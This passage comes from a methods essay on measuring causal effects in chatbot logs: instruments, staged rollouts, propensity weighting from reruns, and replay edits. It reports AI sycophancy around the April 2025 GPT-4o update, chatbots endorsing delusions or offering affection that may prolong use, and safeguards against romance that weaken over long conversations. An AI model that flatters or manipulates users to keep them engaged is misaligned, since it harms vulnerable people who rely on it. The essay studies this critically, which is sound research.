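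The team acknowledges much of this. They describe temporal dependence as "necessary (though not sufficient)" for causal influence and warn that unmeasured confounders or a wrong model could mislead them. They argue that an experiment would provide the best evidence but that inducing delusions in people would be unethical, and that the order of events is better evidence than a correlation that ignores it. This seems reasonable, although an experiment could instead make a chatbot less willing to endorse delusions, which wouldn't raise the same objection. The paper's ethics section lists being "misread as causal evidence" as a risk, but phrases in the abstract such as "humans exert strong but short-lived influence on chatbots" encourage that reading. The team's online summary more carefully calls the results "consistent with feedback loops".

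### Predicting the past

One way to check for a hidden topic is to test whether later replies predict earlier user messages. A reply can't affect a message the user has already sent, so any link must have another source. In the example where only the topic matters, running the calculation backwards gives the same 39% and 4%.

The check can also come out positive because users influence chatbots, as the estimates in *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggest they do. A sharper version would use a reply five turns later and adjust for all the messages in between. By the same estimates, a user's message has almost no direct effect on the chatbot by then, so a remaining link would point to something the model leaves out, such as a lasting topic.

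Another option is to reverse the whole series and rerun the Granger test. If x drives y, the apparent direction of influence should flip. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found in simulations that this check protects against false results from measurement noise but can't rule out a hidden common cause.

The team compared their full model with a second one that has no chatbot influence and no lasting topic. A more direct test would be to give the second model a separate baseline for each conversation, or a topic that changes slowly over the turns, and then measure how much the chatbot's messages still improve the prediction. The team plans to release the labels without the text, which would be enough to try both.

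## Can model updates and random assignment serve as instruments?

Even when a user is compared with herself, changes in her mood or the topic can confound the comparison. An instrument can get around confounders that nobody has measured. It is a source of variation that changes the behaviour being studied, is unrelated to the user's state, and affects continuation only through that behaviour. The best candidate is a new model version that the company gives to randomly chosen users, because random assignment makes the version unrelated to their moods. But new versions usually differ from old ones in many ways, so they rarely affect continuation only through the behaviour being studied.

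### How an instrument works

Suppose a company picks conversations at random at turn 12 and has a new version of its model write that one reply, while the old version writes it in the other conversations. The old version is affectionate in 2% of these replies and the new one in 10%. Users continue for an average of 8.0 more turns after the old version's replies and 8.4 after the new version's.

In every 1,000 conversations, the new version therefore produces 80 more affectionate replies and 400 more turns. If the affection is responsible for all the extra turns, each affectionate reply adds five:

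(8.4 − 8.0) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.4 / 0.08 = 5 turns

Statisticians call this the Wald ratio. It compares everyone who got the new version with everyone who got the old one, so it doesn't matter that lonely users attract more affection from both. It relies on four conditions:

- Relevance: the new version changes how often replies are affectionate.
- Independence: the version a user gets is unrelated to her mood or anything else that affects how long she talks.
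- Exclusion: the version affects how long she talks only by making the reply affectionate or not.
- Monotonicity: the new version is never neutral where the old one would have been affectionate.

Researchers can check relevance in the data, but the survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) explains that they can't test independence or exclusion. Random assignment guarantees independence, but researchers still have to argue that exclusion holds.

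Suppose the new version is also faster, and its speed alone adds 0.2 turns. Then only the other 0.2 turns come from affection, and the true effect is 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 turns. The estimate is double that because the calculation also divides the 0.2 turns from speed by 0.08.

The ratio also applies to only some users. If monotonicity holds, 2% of users would get affection from either version, 90% from neither, and 8% only from the new one. The ratio estimates the average effect on that 8%, whom statisticians call compliers. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), a study of offering GPT-4 to students in a very large coding class, the compliers were students who used it because of the offer. In the chatbot example, someone deep in a romance would probably get affection from either version, so the estimate wouldn't cover the users of most concern.

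Without monotonicity, the Wald ratio can be misleading. Suppose the new version adds affection in 9% of conversations, where it increases length by 4 turns, and removes it in 1%, where it had increased length by 20. Affection rises by a net 8 percentage points, but average length rises by only 0.09 × 4 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.16 turns. The Wald ratio is then 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 turns, less than the effect in either group.

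An instrument is weak if it barely changes the behaviour. With 10,000 conversations per version and a standard deviation of 10 turns, chance could shift the difference in length by about 0.28 turns either way. Dividing by 0.08, the increase in the share of conversations with affection, gives a margin of error of about 3.5 turns. If the new version raised that share only from 2% to 3%, the margin would be about 28 turns, and the 0.2 turns from speed would add 20 turns to the estimate.

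A real update also changes every reply in a conversation, not just one. With about eight more turns to come, a version that is affectionate in 10% of replies instead of 2% produces roughly 0.7 extra affectionate replies after turn 12. Dividing the difference in outcomes between versions by 0.08 would attribute the effect of all these replies to one. Dividing by the total number of affectionate replies doesn't fully solve the problem, because longer conversations contain more of them.

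### What crisis counsellors show

The clearest example of this approach involves human counsellors. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a crisis service should give more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing long messages. They used the first 80 conversations from each of the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many. These counsellors had taken 1,180,473 conversations in total. The outcomes were whether the client rated the conversation as helpful and whether it closed properly, meaning that the client didn't simply stop replying.

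Counsellors choose their shifts, but the study treats the assignment of clients within a shift as random. The counsellor then plays the same role as the model version in the example above. Clients who get a talkative counsellor have different conversations from those who get a terse one, for reasons unrelated to the clients.

Properly closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0, and counsellors whose conversations were longer also closed more of them. These correlations alone don't show that the service should favour counsellors who keep people talking.

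But a client who gives up cuts the conversation short, so a counsellor who happened to get several such clients would have both shorter conversations on average and a lower closure rate. To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues measured length in each counsellor's even-numbered conversations and closure in the odd-numbered ones. Bad luck with clients in one half doesn't affect the other, and the link between length and closure became much weaker.

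The split doesn't remove differences between shifts. Clients and counsellors properly closed 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m., but only 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who always works nights has night-time clients in both halves of the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counsellors only within the same six-hour period, day of the week and three-month window. With that restriction, the link between length and closure was not statistically significant.

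The apparent benefit of positive language also came largely from clients and circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the client's wording still predicted better ratings. In a simulation that assigned each shift's conversations to the quarter of counsellors with the most promising habits, ratings improved in 74% of shifts.

The assignment wasn't perfectly random, because the service gave priority to clearly suicidal clients, and experienced counsellors could handle several conversations at once. Exclusion is also a problem, because long messages may be a sign of eloquence, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and telling counsellors to write more might then achieve nothing. The study estimates the effect of assigning a different counsellor rather than the effect of changing one of a counsellor's habits.

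An analyst could apply both corrections to a service that assigns models at random, measuring each model's affection in half of its conversations and continuation in the other half. But such a service might have five models rather than 4,861 counsellors, and with so few, the most affectionate model could easily also be the fastest.

### Companies' own experiments

Chatbot companies often give a new model to a random group of users before releasing it to everyone. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the company tested eight new versions for seven days each, and seven of them increased engagement. One version, V11, raised engagement among active users by 18.2%.

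These tests are strong evidence that a new model can change how much people use a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about which features caused the change, because several features changed. Across the series of versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the characters began to generate pictures. Emoji use spiked in both V11 and V12, but engagement jumped with V11 and stalled with V12, so emoji alone can't explain the gains.

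A staged rollout is just as good if the company picks the early users at random. If the rollout starts with one country or with paying customers, the early users may differ from the rest. Rollouts by region could still be useful where nothing better exists. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of programmers who adopted Claude Code, lists regional rollouts, price changes and eligibility cutoffs as the kind of outside variation it would need for a firmer causal claim.

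*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week test on the mental-health app Ash, with about 6,700 users in each group. The new model raised the share of users who returned within seven days by 2.6 percentage points, while sessions became 19% shorter and total active time didn't change significantly. So return rates and session length can move in opposite directions.

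Several things that users did in their messages also became more common. If we wrongly treat each in turn as the only route from the new model to the user's return, we can calculate a Wald ratio for each:

| What users did more often | Increase, in percentage points | Implied rise in return if every message did this instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed positive emotion | 1.90 | 137 points |
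| Agreed with the chatbot | 1.54 | 169 points |
| Gained an insight | 0.95 | 274 points |
| Appreciated the chatbot | 0.73 | 356 points |

A probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, so all of these figures are impossible. Extrapolating from a change of one or two points is risky, but the main problem is that each row is calculated as if a single behaviour produced the whole effect of the new model. Some of these behaviours may not even be causes, since a user who is happier with the app might both agree with it more and come back more often.

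The Ash test measures the effect of deploying one model rather than another, which Fresh and Shin distinguish from the effect of a single feature. Measuring the effect of deployment doesn't require the exclusion restriction, and may be enough for a company deciding whether to release a model.

Several experiments together can sometimes separate the effects of different features. Suppose one new version raises affection by 8 percentage points and the share of replies that end in a question by 10, and adds 0.4 turns. Another raises affection by 2 points and questions by 10, and adds 0.25 turns. They differ by 6 points of affection and 0.15 turns, so an affectionate reply adds 0.15/0.06 = 2.5 turns. Affection therefore accounts for 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2 of the first version's 0.4 turns, and the remaining 0.2 implies that a question adds 0.2/0.10 = 2 turns.

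This works only if the effects are additive and the same for both versions, and if nothing else changed. The analyst also needs at least as many experiments as features that matter. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develops a more general method that uses a company's past randomised experiments as instruments. Under further assumptions, the method can also correct for some violations of exclusion. This is a promising use for old experiments, though simple ways of pooling many weak instruments can bias the estimate towards the confounded comparison.

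### Routing, comparison sites and outages

A service can also choose a model at random for each conversation. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of software agents, assigned one variant to each new conversation and kept it if the user returned to that conversation. The same person could therefore try several variants, which allows comparisons within a user. The disadvantage is spillover between conversations. An affectionate conversation on Monday may affect how long someone talks on Tuesday, whichever variant she gets then, and saved notes can carry the affection into the later conversation.

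Routing isn't always random. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that in late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through sensitive or emotional conversations, whatever model the user had chosen. In those logs, a change of model may indicate that the user has become upset, so independence fails. Independence is also doubtful when users choose the model themselves. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) treats users' own move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a natural intervention and finds that their wording became more varied afterwards, as it is when people first try a chatbot. But people may switch because they have a new kind of task, which would also change their wording.

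Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena show visitors replies from two anonymous models that the site picks. These comparisons are useful for studying which reply people prefer, but less useful for studying continuation, because the visitor sees both replies before deciding whether to write again. If one reply is affectionate and the other neutral, we can't tell from her next message which one kept her there. Many visitors also come to test models, and may react differently from someone who comes for company.

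Outages are unrelated to any one user's mood, but people who use a chatbot for longer are more likely to run into one. For this reason, *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), which used ChatGPT outages as an instrument for how much students relied on it for coursework, adjusted for how long each student took over a question. But an outage removes the chatbot's affection along with its facts and homework help. Outages could help show what happens to people who lose access for an evening, but not whether affection prolongs a conversation, because the outage itself ends the conversation.

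### When everyone gets the update at once

If a company changes the model for everyone on the same day, there is no group left on the old version. An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend as the comparison instead:

y(t) = a + b × t + c × after(t) + d × after(t) × (t − t₀) + error

Here y(t) is the average outcome on day t, t₀ is the day of the update, and after(t) is 1 from that day on and 0 before it. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c is the jump at the update, and d is the change in trend. The jump measures the update's effect only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time.

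Researchers can run a placebo test by looking for jumps on dates when nothing happened. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) studied whether a website's redesign brought it more visitors from ChatGPT when such visits were already rising. The placebo test gave a p-value of 0.16, so the jump after the redesign could plausibly have been chance. A change in how the site filtered out bots also altered which visits were counted.

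Another problem is that a popular release may change the user population by attracting new people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that trends in Bing Copilot logs came from differences between people who had started at different times, not from changes in the same people.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, measures public posts rather than conversations. It lists 30 changes to chatbots that people use for companionship, and models 19 of them with about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. It compares the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before, and uses forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for outside events. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes.

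However, Do and colleagues included a change only if it ended a service or cut off access to a companion, or if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The sample therefore leaves out updates that people accepted calmly, so the study can't show how much distress a typical update causes. The people posting may also change, since a controversy brings upset users to a forum.

Companies may also keep adjusting a model after the update that researchers study. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats Replika's removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment, but notes that the company may have altered its filters several times afterwards. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers only the first 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, partly because OpenAI was changing the new model without public documentation. A short window avoids later changes, but it mostly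 captures first reactions, including anger at losing the old model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known sudden change in a harmful behaviour came when an update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the order of the rollback.

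| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI released the update in stages |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the old version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

OpenAI's update looks like a good natural experiment. The model's behaviour changed sharply, and OpenAI hadn't drawn attention to the update, so few people could have planned their conversations around it. The company also reversed the change within days. If sycophancy keeps people talking, conversations should have become longer after the release and shorter again after the rollback, and few confounders would appear and disappear on the same dates.

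But the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI believes each may have contributed to the sycophancy. Better memory or fresher information might also keep people talking even without sycophancy, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

The update's timing also makes comparison difficult. Everyone had the unaltered update only from some point on Friday until late on Sunday, so the analyst has to compare one weekend with others, and the weekend before was Easter. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how the flattery went viral on social media. People who opened ChatGPT to see it for themselves would have had unusual conversations, and the publicity came and went at nearly the same time as the update.

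The staggered rollback allows a better comparison, called difference-in-differences. Suppose that when free users got the old version back, their conversations went from an average of 8.4 further turns to 8.0, while those of paying users, who were still waiting, went from 9.6 to 9.5. The estimated effect of the rollback is

(8.0 − 8.4) − (9.5 − 9.6) = −0.3 turns

The paying users' small decline estimates the effect of everything else that changed that night, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed equally. If sycophantic replies also fell by 8 percentage points more among free users than among paying users, the Wald ratio would be 0.3/0.08 = 3.75 turns per sycophantic reply. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) combined the two methods this way to study customer-service staff at Alibaba, where access to an AI assistant was the instrument for using it.

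In the real rollback, the gap between free and paying users seems to have lasted less than a day. By then, the new system prompt had removed much of the sycophancy, so the remaining difference between the versions may have been a weak instrument.

OpenAI may have better evidence from before the release. It tested the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage patterns with those of other users. The results looked good, but the test did not specifically measure sycophancy. If OpenAI assigned those users at random and still has the logs, it could label the replies for sycophancy now and compare the two groups. The weekend and the publicity would not distort this comparison, but it still could not separate the effects of the changes bundled into the update.

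## Is the randomness in a chatbot's replies an experiment?

A company's test of a new model changes many things at once, but replies also vary within a single version of a model. It may answer the same message affectionately on one run and neutrally on the next. Once the model's input is fixed, this variation is random, so every reply is potentially a small experiment. To use a reply this way, an analyst needs the complete input and a way to find out how likely the model was to behave as it did.

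### How a model draws a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given its input and what it has written so far, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply to the same input every time, so the replies don't vary enough to serve as an experiment.

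Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats a model as a set of probabilities for its possible replies to each input. On this view, anyone who wants to know what the model might have written can simply run it again. (The random numbers really come from a fixed calculation inside a computer, but that calculation has no access to the user's mood.)

A user's loneliness can affect the reply only through the model's input. Given that input, the draw is like the flip of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads is the propensity. The user influences that chance but has no further effect on the result.

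This also helps because almost every prefix is unique by turn 12. Two different prefixes that each have a 60% chance of an affectionate reply are like two flips of equally biased coins, so an analyst can compare them without an exact match for either.

### Weighting by the propensity

Suppose a log contains 1,000 emotional prefixes, where the propensity for affection is 0.6, and 1,000 practical ones, where it is 0.05. Users write again 90% of the time after the emotional prefixes and 50% of the time after the practical ones, regardless of the reply. Of the 650 users who receive affection, 565 write again (87%). Of the 1,350 who don't receive it, 835 write again (62%). The gap of 25 percentage points comes entirely from the prefixes.

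Inverse-propensity weighting removes it by counting each conversation 1/p times, where p is the probability of the kind of reply it received.

| Prefix and reply | Conversations | Users who write again | Weight | Weighted conversations | Weighted users who write again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, affectionate | 600 | 540 | 1/0.60 = 1.67 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Practical, affectionate | 50 | 25 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 1,000 | 500 |
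| Emotional, neutral | 400 | 360 | 1/0.40 = 2.5 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Practical, neutral | 950 | 475 | 1/0.95 = 1.05 | 1,000 | 500 |

After weighting, each kind of reply has 1,000 emotional and 1,000 practical prefixes. In each group, 1,400 of 2,000 users (70%) write again, so the analyst correctly finds no effect.

These are the weights of a marginal structural model, but here the probabilities can come from the chatbot, so researchers don't have to estimate them or measure loneliness.

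Studies of real logs have mostly relied on estimates or on matching. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that users engaged more after a model asked a curious question than after matched questions of other kinds. The comparison adjusted for features such as reply length, but a subject that fascinates the user could still cause both the curious question and the engagement.

Kireyev estimates the chance of a refusal from the content and riskiness of the prompt. In his largest group, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations come from internet addresses that appear more than once, often with nearly identical prompts. In one check for this kind of repetition, a positive effect of refusals on continuation shrank to 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. He attributes the original result to persistent users, who get more refusals because they keep resubmitting risky prompts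 and who also keep writing. Running the model again on each prompt to measure the chance of refusal would stop that persistence from confounding the comparison.

### Storing the reply that nobody saw

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose storing at least one reply that the user could have received but didn't. The analyst keeps the pairs in which one reply is affectionate and the other neutral, then compares users who saw the affectionate one with users who saw the neutral one:

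effect = E[Y | saw affectionate, neutral unseen] − E[Y | saw neutral, affectionate unseen]

Y is 1 if the user writes again and 0 if she doesn't. The main assumption is that chance decided which reply of the pair she saw, regardless of how she would have responded to each. In the simplest case, each reply had a 50% chance of being shown. This holds if the unseen reply is an independent draw from the same model on the same input, because the two replies were equally likely to come in the opposite order. The analyst then doesn't need to know the propensity, which is the model's probability of producing a given reply.

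In the example, one extra draw per prefix gives about 480 mixed pairs from emotional prefixes and 95 from practical ones. Half the users in each set saw the affectionate reply, and 83% wrote again whichever reply they saw. This is higher than 70% because emotional prefixes produce more mixed pairs. If affection raised continuation by 5 points after emotional prefixes only, the weighted estimate would be 2.5 points and the estimate from pairs would be 4.2 points. Both estimates would be correct, but they average over different conversations.

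Athey and colleagues drop pairs in which both replies are affectionate or both are neutral. The affectionate pairs come mostly from emotional prefixes and the neutral pairs mostly from practical ones, so including them would bring the confounding back.

The unseen reply also provides a check, because it can't affect anyone. In the example, 87% of users write again when the *unseen* reply is affectionate and 62% when it is neutral. The figures are the same for the replies users did see, so the raw gap can't show that reading an affectionate reply keeps people talking.

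Athey and colleagues prove that their method works under its assumptions and illustrate it with a constructed example in which a system shows concrete loan pitches to people who like them. A simple regression gives the wrong answer, and adjusting for people's recorded preferences fixes it only if the system doesn't also respond to unrecorded traits. The comparison within pairs gives the right answer either way. They don't apply the method to a real chat log, so how well it works there is unknown.

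Measuring the effect of a rare behaviour takes a lot of data. If about 70% of users continue, measuring an effect to within one percentage point takes roughly 32,000 mixed pairs. With a propensity of 2%, only about 4% of extra draws produce a mixed pair, so the analyst would need around 820,000 of them.

### Two routes to the propensity

Some companies let developers see the logarithm of each token's probability. Adding these up gives the logarithm of the probability of that exact reply. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The propensity for affection is the sum of such probabilities over every affectionate reply, and there are far too many to list.

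Athey and colleagues suggest using the log-probabilities of the seen and unseen replies to calculate the chance that the user saw one rather than the other:

P(saw a) = p(a) / [p(a) + p(b)]

This formula is correct for a system that first selects two items and then chooses between them in proportion to those probabilities. It seems to be wrong for two replies that a model draws independently, where the chance is one half. For example, if both replies are 100 tokens long, and each token has a probability of 0.50 in one reply and 0.45 in the other, the formula gives odds of about 38,000 to 1, when the actual odds are even.

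Log-probabilities are also becoming harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that requests for them fail on reasoning models, though GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned some with reasoning turned off. A developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, unlike the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

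A more practical way to estimate the propensity is to run the model many times on the stored input, label the new replies, and calculate the share that are affectionate. Small errors in this estimate matter because the weight is 1 divided by the propensity. If the true propensity is 0.05, the weight should be 20, but an estimate of 0.10 lowers it to 10 and an estimate of 0.01 raises it to 100.

Athey and colleagues describe a way to avoid this bias. If the user saw an affectionate reply, the analyst keeps drawing replies until, say, five are affectionate, then divides the number of draws by five to get the weight. With a propensity of 0.05, this takes 100 draws on average, which gives the correct weight of 20. Any single weight may be too high or too low, but the errors average out.

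These weights are meant for the full set of replies that users saw. Athey and colleagues' formula applies them to mixed pairs, which again suits a system that chooses between two fixed items. If each mixed pair contains a fresh draw from the model, its two replies already had equal chances of being shown, and weighting them corrects for the propensity twice. In the example, 62% of users would then appear to write again after affection and 87% after a neutral reply, which is the original error in the opposite direction.

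### What the stored input must contain

To draw replies from the same probabilities as the original chatbot, the analyst needs the same model version, temperature, system prompt and saved notes, and any filter the company applied before showing the reply. Most logs lack several of these. A saved note that the chatbot is the user's "partner" might make affectionate replies more likely, and users with such notes are probably more attached to the chatbot.

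Athey and colleagues offer a test. Among prefixes where 60% of the new draws are affectionate, about 60% of the replies that users saw should be affectionate too. A mismatch means that the rerun differs from the original system. (The prefixes have to be a fair sample, unlike the passages in *DelusionEval*, which the researchers picked for their bad replies.)

Logs can pass this test even when information is missing from them. Suppose 1,000 prefixes each have a 60% chance of getting an affectionate reply when the analyst reruns them without notes. In the original conversations, half the users had notes that raised the chance to 90%, and half had notes that lowered it to 30%. Then 60% of the original replies were affectionate, as the test requires. If 95% of the first group and 85% of the second write again whatever the reply, the analyst will find that 92.5% of users write again after an affectionate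 reply and 86.25% after a neutral one. Because the notes are missing, affection appears to raise the rate by about 6 points when it has no effect.

### Prefixes where the reply was never in doubt

If an affectionate reply is certain or impossible after a given prefix, there is nothing to compare, and if it is nearly certain or nearly impossible, the prefix produces huge weights. Marginal structural models have the same problem. Running the chatbot again can identify these prefixes, but it can't supply the missing comparison.

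The usual answer is to drop prefixes with extreme propensities. A 10% cutoff would remove all the practical prefixes from the example. In real logs, it could also remove people who are deep in a romance, the group that safety researchers worry about most.

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, changes the question instead. Rather than ask what would happen if every reply were affectionate or none were, he asks what would happen if the odds of affection changed by some factor. For a factor δ, a propensity q becomes

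δq / (δq + 1 − q)

Halving the odds lowers a propensity of 0.6 to 0.43 and one of 0.99 to 0.98, but leaves one of exactly 1 unchanged. No reply then gets a weight above 2. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) reviews this approach and its extension to repeated treatments. The approach suits a company considering making its model a little less affectionate, but it can't predict what would happen if a chatbot that is always affectionate stopped being affectionate.

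### Affection comes with other features

Feature bundling remains a problem because each random draw produces a whole reply, including its length and any closing question, not just its affection. Athey and colleagues accept this limitation and define their result as the effect of affection as this model produces it.

They argue that this is the relevant effect for a company deciding whether to steer its model. That would be true if the company drew two replies each time and showed the less affectionate one. But adding an instruction to the system prompt could lead the model to write neutral replies unlike those it now writes by chance.

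To separate the effect of affection from that of questions, the analyst can use pairs of replies that differ in affection but match in whether they end in a question. If the model never writes one without the other, no such pairs exist.

It's harder to adjust for features that nobody thought to label. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adjusts for them using the language model's own internal representation of the text, which can capture features such as length. However, as *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains, a representation can also contain the feature under study. If it reveals whether a reply is affectionate, then no affectionate reply has the same representation as an unaffectionate one, so we can't compare the two kinds while holding the representation fixed.

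### From one reply to a whole conversation

Each random draw tests one reply within its conversation. Health researchers measure similar effects in micro-randomised trials, which randomise each participant many times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) gives an estimator for trials in which the probabilities are known but depend on the participant's history, as they do in a chat. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) points out that the effect at one time depends on how the trial assigns treatment at other times.

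This dependence could be strong with chatbots. A user might leave only after five neutral replies in a row. If her chatbot is nearly always affectionate, one neutral reply has no effect on whether she stays, but removing all the affection ends the conversation in five turns. Adding up the effects of single replies would give zero. Fresh and Shin therefore list the effect of one message separately from the effect of cumulative exposure, which they call dosage.

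Weighting can in principle estimate the effect of a whole sequence of replies, but the weights multiply. If each reply has a 50% chance of being affectionate, each affectionate reply has a weight of 2, and a run of 20 has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Only about one conversation in a million will contain such a run, so even a huge log may have only one example.

The same problem arises when analysts use old logs to predict how a new model would perform. They weight each step by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

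*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights the situations a system tends to be in, which avoids multiplying probability ratios over whole histories. In a chat, almost every conversation so far is a new situation unless the analyst reduces it to a few features, such as topic and length. The features left out could then confound the result again. For now, a log can give much better evidence about the effect of one reply than about the effect of a month of affectionate replies.

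### Why regenerated replies are misleading

The rejected reply in a ChatGPT export can't be treated as an unseen alternative to the regenerated one. The user saw it, and she asked for the second reply because of her reaction to it.

Suppose half of all replies are affectionate, and users ask for another after 20% of neutral replies and 5% of affectionate ones. Then 80% of the rejected replies are neutral, compared with half of their replacements. An analyst would therefore find more affection in the branches that continued than in the abandoned ones. This comparison reflects what makes people ask for another reply, which may differ from what makes them stay, and it omits everyone who disliked a reply and left without requesting another.

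The replacement is still a random draw, so an analyst can study whether users write again after it. The results would apply only to people who ask for replacements, and the log must keep the replacements they rejected. Otherwise, someone who keeps asking until she gets a declaration of love will always seem to have received one. The script in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* and the converter that *ChatGPT Export Format* documents both leave out rejected replies, because they start at the current reply and work backwards.

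Public comparison sites don't provide an unseen reply either, because visitors read both. In about two months of data from one such site, compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found 57,859 conversations with both first answers recorded, but we can't use them for this reason.

### Who could run this study

The companies that run chatbots are in the best position to study this, because they can store the model's complete input, the user's next message and the model itself. They already measure engagement, as Nie and colleagues describe for Meta's AI characters. A company could pick a random sample of turns, generate extra replies for each one afterwards and label those replies. Users would see only the replies they would have received anyway.

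Outside researchers need a model that still runs. Athey and colleagues are fairly optimistic, since providers have kept many older models available, but the models that matter for existing logs are disappearing. The conversations in Kireyev's largest group used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that is due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. Most of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected came from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date it was removed from ChatGPT, and OpenAI plans to shut down two remaining versions for developers on 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after that.

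A more durable option is for researchers to run their own chatbot. The WildChat team did something close to this by offering OpenAI's models through its own apps, as Hicke and Tomlinson explain. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, researchers could store every input in full and draw more replies years later. The chatbot's users might not resemble people who spend their evenings with a companion app, but the propensities would be available for every reply.

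## Does a long conversation make the model behave worse?

Researchers can study how conversation length affects the model more easily than how the model affects conversation length, because they can rerun a model but not a user. In a replay, no user can leave partway through, so the mix of users stays the same from turn to turn, unlike in the example of patient and restless users.

Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against romance and claims of sentience may degrade over many turns. Developers have said similar things about their own products. But several things usually increase as a conversation continues, and "length" could refer to any of them.

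### Four meanings of length

A conversation of 100 turns contains more text than one of five, and language models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Long conversations also usually differ in content, because people rarely need 100 turns for a simple request such as a recipe. The model has had more chances to lapse, for example by writing a love letter, and any lapse stays in the prefix. The user may also have kept pressing for something the model at first declined to give.

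If the amount of text is the problem, a company could shorten the input or repeat its instructions. Preventing the first lapse matters most if the model's own lapses are the problem. Replay can separate the two causes by changing one at a time.

| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Adds neutral turns before the last user message | The last message and all the relevant history |
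| Content | Replaces the earlier turns with equally long ones on another subject | The last message and the amount of text |
| The model's own lapses | Replaces each lapse with a sound reply | Every user message |
| A user who keeps pressing | Replaces the repeated requests with neutral messages | The last message and the number of turns |

Cutting the history down to the last message is the simplest replay, but it removes all four at once.

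Suppose a user asks "Do you love me?" after 40 turns of romance, and the model says yes in 60% of reruns. Removing the history lowers this to 10%. Replacing the romance with 40 turns about tax also gives 10%, so the amount of text makes no difference. Keeping the romance but replacing the model's own declarations of love with friendly, neutral replies gives 30%. The model's declarations therefore account for 30 of the 50 percentage points, and the user's messages for the other 20. This split depends on the order of the edits, because the declarations might add much less to a conversation in which the user had never been romantic.

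Editing can also make a conversation incoherent. If a neutral reply replaces the love letter at turn 12, the user's next message may still thank the chatbot for the letter, and the model may react to the mismatch. Researchers could check for this by replacing a harmless reply in the same way and seeing whether the propensity changes.

### Adding turns that contain nothing

The most direct test of length uses ordinary facts rather than harmful behaviour. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) gave three small open-weight models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test. Each question appeared on its own or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained empty procedural confirmations, material related to the question, vague references to invented things, or hints at the wrong answer. The models could also answer "I don't know".

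With the empty confirmations, the ratio of right to wrong answers improved in all three models as the conversation grew. In two of them, the confirmations lowered accuracy at first, but the improvement with length made up for it. The ratio declined with length only in Qwen2.5, and only when the earlier turns contained misleading hints. That decline was less than a fifth as steep as the model's improvement with empty confirmations. Qwen2.5 also grew more confident as the hints accumulated, becoming less likely to answer "I don't know".

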